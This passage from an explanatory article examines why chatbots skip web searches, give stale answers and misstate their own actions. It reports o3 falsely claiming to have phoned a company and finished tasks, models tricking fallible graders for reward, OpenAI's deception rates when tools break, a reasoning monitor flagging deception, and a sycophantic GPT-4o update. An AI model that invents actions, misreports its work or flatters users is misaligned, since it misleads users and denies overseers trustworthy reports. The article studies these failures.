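Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disputes this explanation. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center for Digital Journalism put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers concluded that the problem was ChatGPT's inconsistency about when to search. The amount of news coverage online or the settings of the two accounts may also have differed, but the cutoff alone can't explain why the answer changed.

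Perplexity's answer to *Wired* was that no credible reporting supported the story and that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025". It attributed any claims to the contrary to probable misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. The date gave readers little reason to check for newer events, because the rest of the answer dismissed those events as false, though a researcher counting staleness disclosures might still count it as one. Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told *Wired* that the system had flagged the question as likely fraud. According to the Tow Center, such a flag can make the system devote less computation to a question and fall back on old data.

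Search didn't always lead chatbots to the right answer. Republic World (2026), an Indian news outlet, asked several chatbots whether Donald Trump had captured Maduro, and most answered correctly. ChatGPT found news articles and social media posts about the capture but described them as speculative and rejected the premise. This response could result from relying too heavily on older knowledge or from learned caution about breaking news.

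The evidence here points mainly to product design. Searching costs money and slows answers, so companies use automated systems to decide when a search is worthwhile, and they don't publish exactly how those systems work. The Tow Center calls ChatGPT's failure to search a product defect because OpenAI advertises that the chatbot will decide when to use the web.

Users' preferences may still affect that decision. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, partly based on whether the question needed tools. The router learned from how often users preferred a response, when they switched models and whether answers were correct. If users liked quick answers, the router might send fewer questions to the slower model, which could lead to fewer searches. The reward for correctness would have the opposite effect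 when the correct answer required a search. Nobody has shown that the router caused the error about Maduro, but preferences can change what users see through the router without changing the chatbot's own training.

### Claims to have looked, phoned or calculated

OpenAI acknowledges that o3, the reasoning model that GPT-5 replaced, sometimes made false claims about its actions, reported tasks as complete when they weren't, and invented past experiences. In the blog post *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a case in which o3 claimed to have confirmed by phone how the coffee company Blue Bottle makes its oatmeal, supposedly making several calls in eight seconds. A rater could reject that claim as impossible, but would need a record of the model's tool use to reject a plausible claim such as "I searched the company's website".

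OpenAI gives two possible sources for such behavior. A model may learn some of it from deceptive text in pretraining. It may also learn during reinforcement learning to sound overconfident or trick fallible graders, because doing so earns a high reward. The second source is the closest match in these cases to the hypothesized mechanism. But the graders may not be people, so this doesn't show that human raters like presence claims.

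Halstead and Westover suggest a more specific cause for false claims by o3-mini, a smaller model. They gave it a program and told it to carry out the algorithm exactly as written and report the result. The task was too hard to do reliably, but the model claimed to have done it. They suspect the cause is a part of OpenAI's safety training in which a reward model scores the answer without seeing the reasoning behind it, so a false claim to have followed every step can score as well as a true one. They offer this as a hypothesis, along with other explanations and experiments to distinguish between them.

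A chatbot can also disclose its training cutoff and then imply that the cutoff no longer matters. In *GPT-4 Turbo Knowledge cutoff Issues*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user imitated the format of an early chatbot and asked the model for its cutoff. It replied that its training text came from before October 2019, but that it continued to "learn and improve with each conversation". Adding "GPT-3" or "GPT-4" to the prompt changed the stated cutoff to 2020 or 2021, which suggests that the model was guessing the date from its name. The user blamed the examples used to tune the models, and imitation of such examples would explain the answer without any preference for sounding current.

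### OpenAI's tests with missing tools

OpenAI tried to train GPT-5's reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, to admit when it couldn't do something. It gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for saying so. In some of these tasks, OpenAI disabled the web browser or made it return errors, because earlier models had invented information when their tools were unreliable. In others, it removed something the question depended on, such as an image.

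The GPT-5 system card then compares GPT-5 with o3 in similar situations. The rates below are the share of responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive, meaning they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle, such as no network access | 47% | 17% |
| Questions that need a browser, with broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
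| Questions about images, with the images removed | 87% | 9% |

These results are strong evidence that language models don't inevitably make false claims like o3's. They don't isolate the effect of the new rewards, because the two models also differed in other ways. The tests also closely resembled the training tasks. On the broader AbstentionBench, the rate of correct abstention rose only from 44% to 53%.

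A failed tool is probably easier for a chatbot to report than outdated knowledge. A broken browser returns an error and a missing image leaves an obvious gap, but a model gets no such signal when it recalls a gold price from June and doesn't try to look up a newer one. A model could therefore do well on the browsing test and still give stale prices without a warning.

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show that a developer can greatly increase how often a model declines to answer from one generation to the next. Without web access, o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, leaving about 1% unanswered. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, leaving about 52% unanswered. The change was much smaller for the larger models, from almost no unanswered questions for o3 to about 5% for gpt-5-thinking. SimpleQA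 doesn't measure whether models disclose that their information may be out of date.

False claims also became less common in ordinary use. In conversations representative of real traffic, OpenAI's monitor of the models' reasoning flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. These figures combine many kinds of deception, some of them minor. One kind became more common, in which the model decided not to cite sources despite instructions to do so, often because it had no relevant ones.

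OpenAI was still checking for such behavior in 2026. Before releasing GPT-5.4, it had the new model write a new final reply for recent conversations. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations among the deceptive behaviors in this check, and notes that earlier research had found it in GPT-5.1. OpenAI concluded that the new model was unlikely to bring a very large increase in misaligned behavior, but this does not show that false claims about tool use had stopped.

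### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented case of user feedback changing a chatbot concerns flattery. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed its written instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

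According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

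The evidence that the buttons played a role is good but incomplete. OpenAI could see how it had trained the model, and it had little to gain from blaming its own reward signal. But it called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and included fresher data. OpenAI didn't publish a test that isolated the new signal. Users also rate one answer at a time with the buttons instead of comparing two.

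User preferences also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but users in small-scale A/B tests seemed to like it. These tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results. A company could therefore select a model that users prefer even if it never trained the model on their ratings. If two versions differed in how often they disclosed that their information might be old, such tests could favor the one that disclosed it less often.

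Judging from how thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons work, short-term feedback would be a poor guide to whether it is useful for a chatbot to disclose that its information may be out of date. A user who reads that a chatbot has no current gold price can press thumbs-down immediately, while a user who gets an old price may discover the error days later or never. OpenAI reported no change in how often the April model mentioned its cutoff or claimed to have checked something, so the case supports the link between rewards and behavior but not the claim that rewards made these disclosures less common.

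When OpenAI later trained GPT-5, it scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward to reduce it. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. Other differences between the models may explain part of the drop. The April repair began with changes to the model's written instructions, but OpenAI notes that these have less effect than changes to training, so the longer-term repair relied on new rewards.
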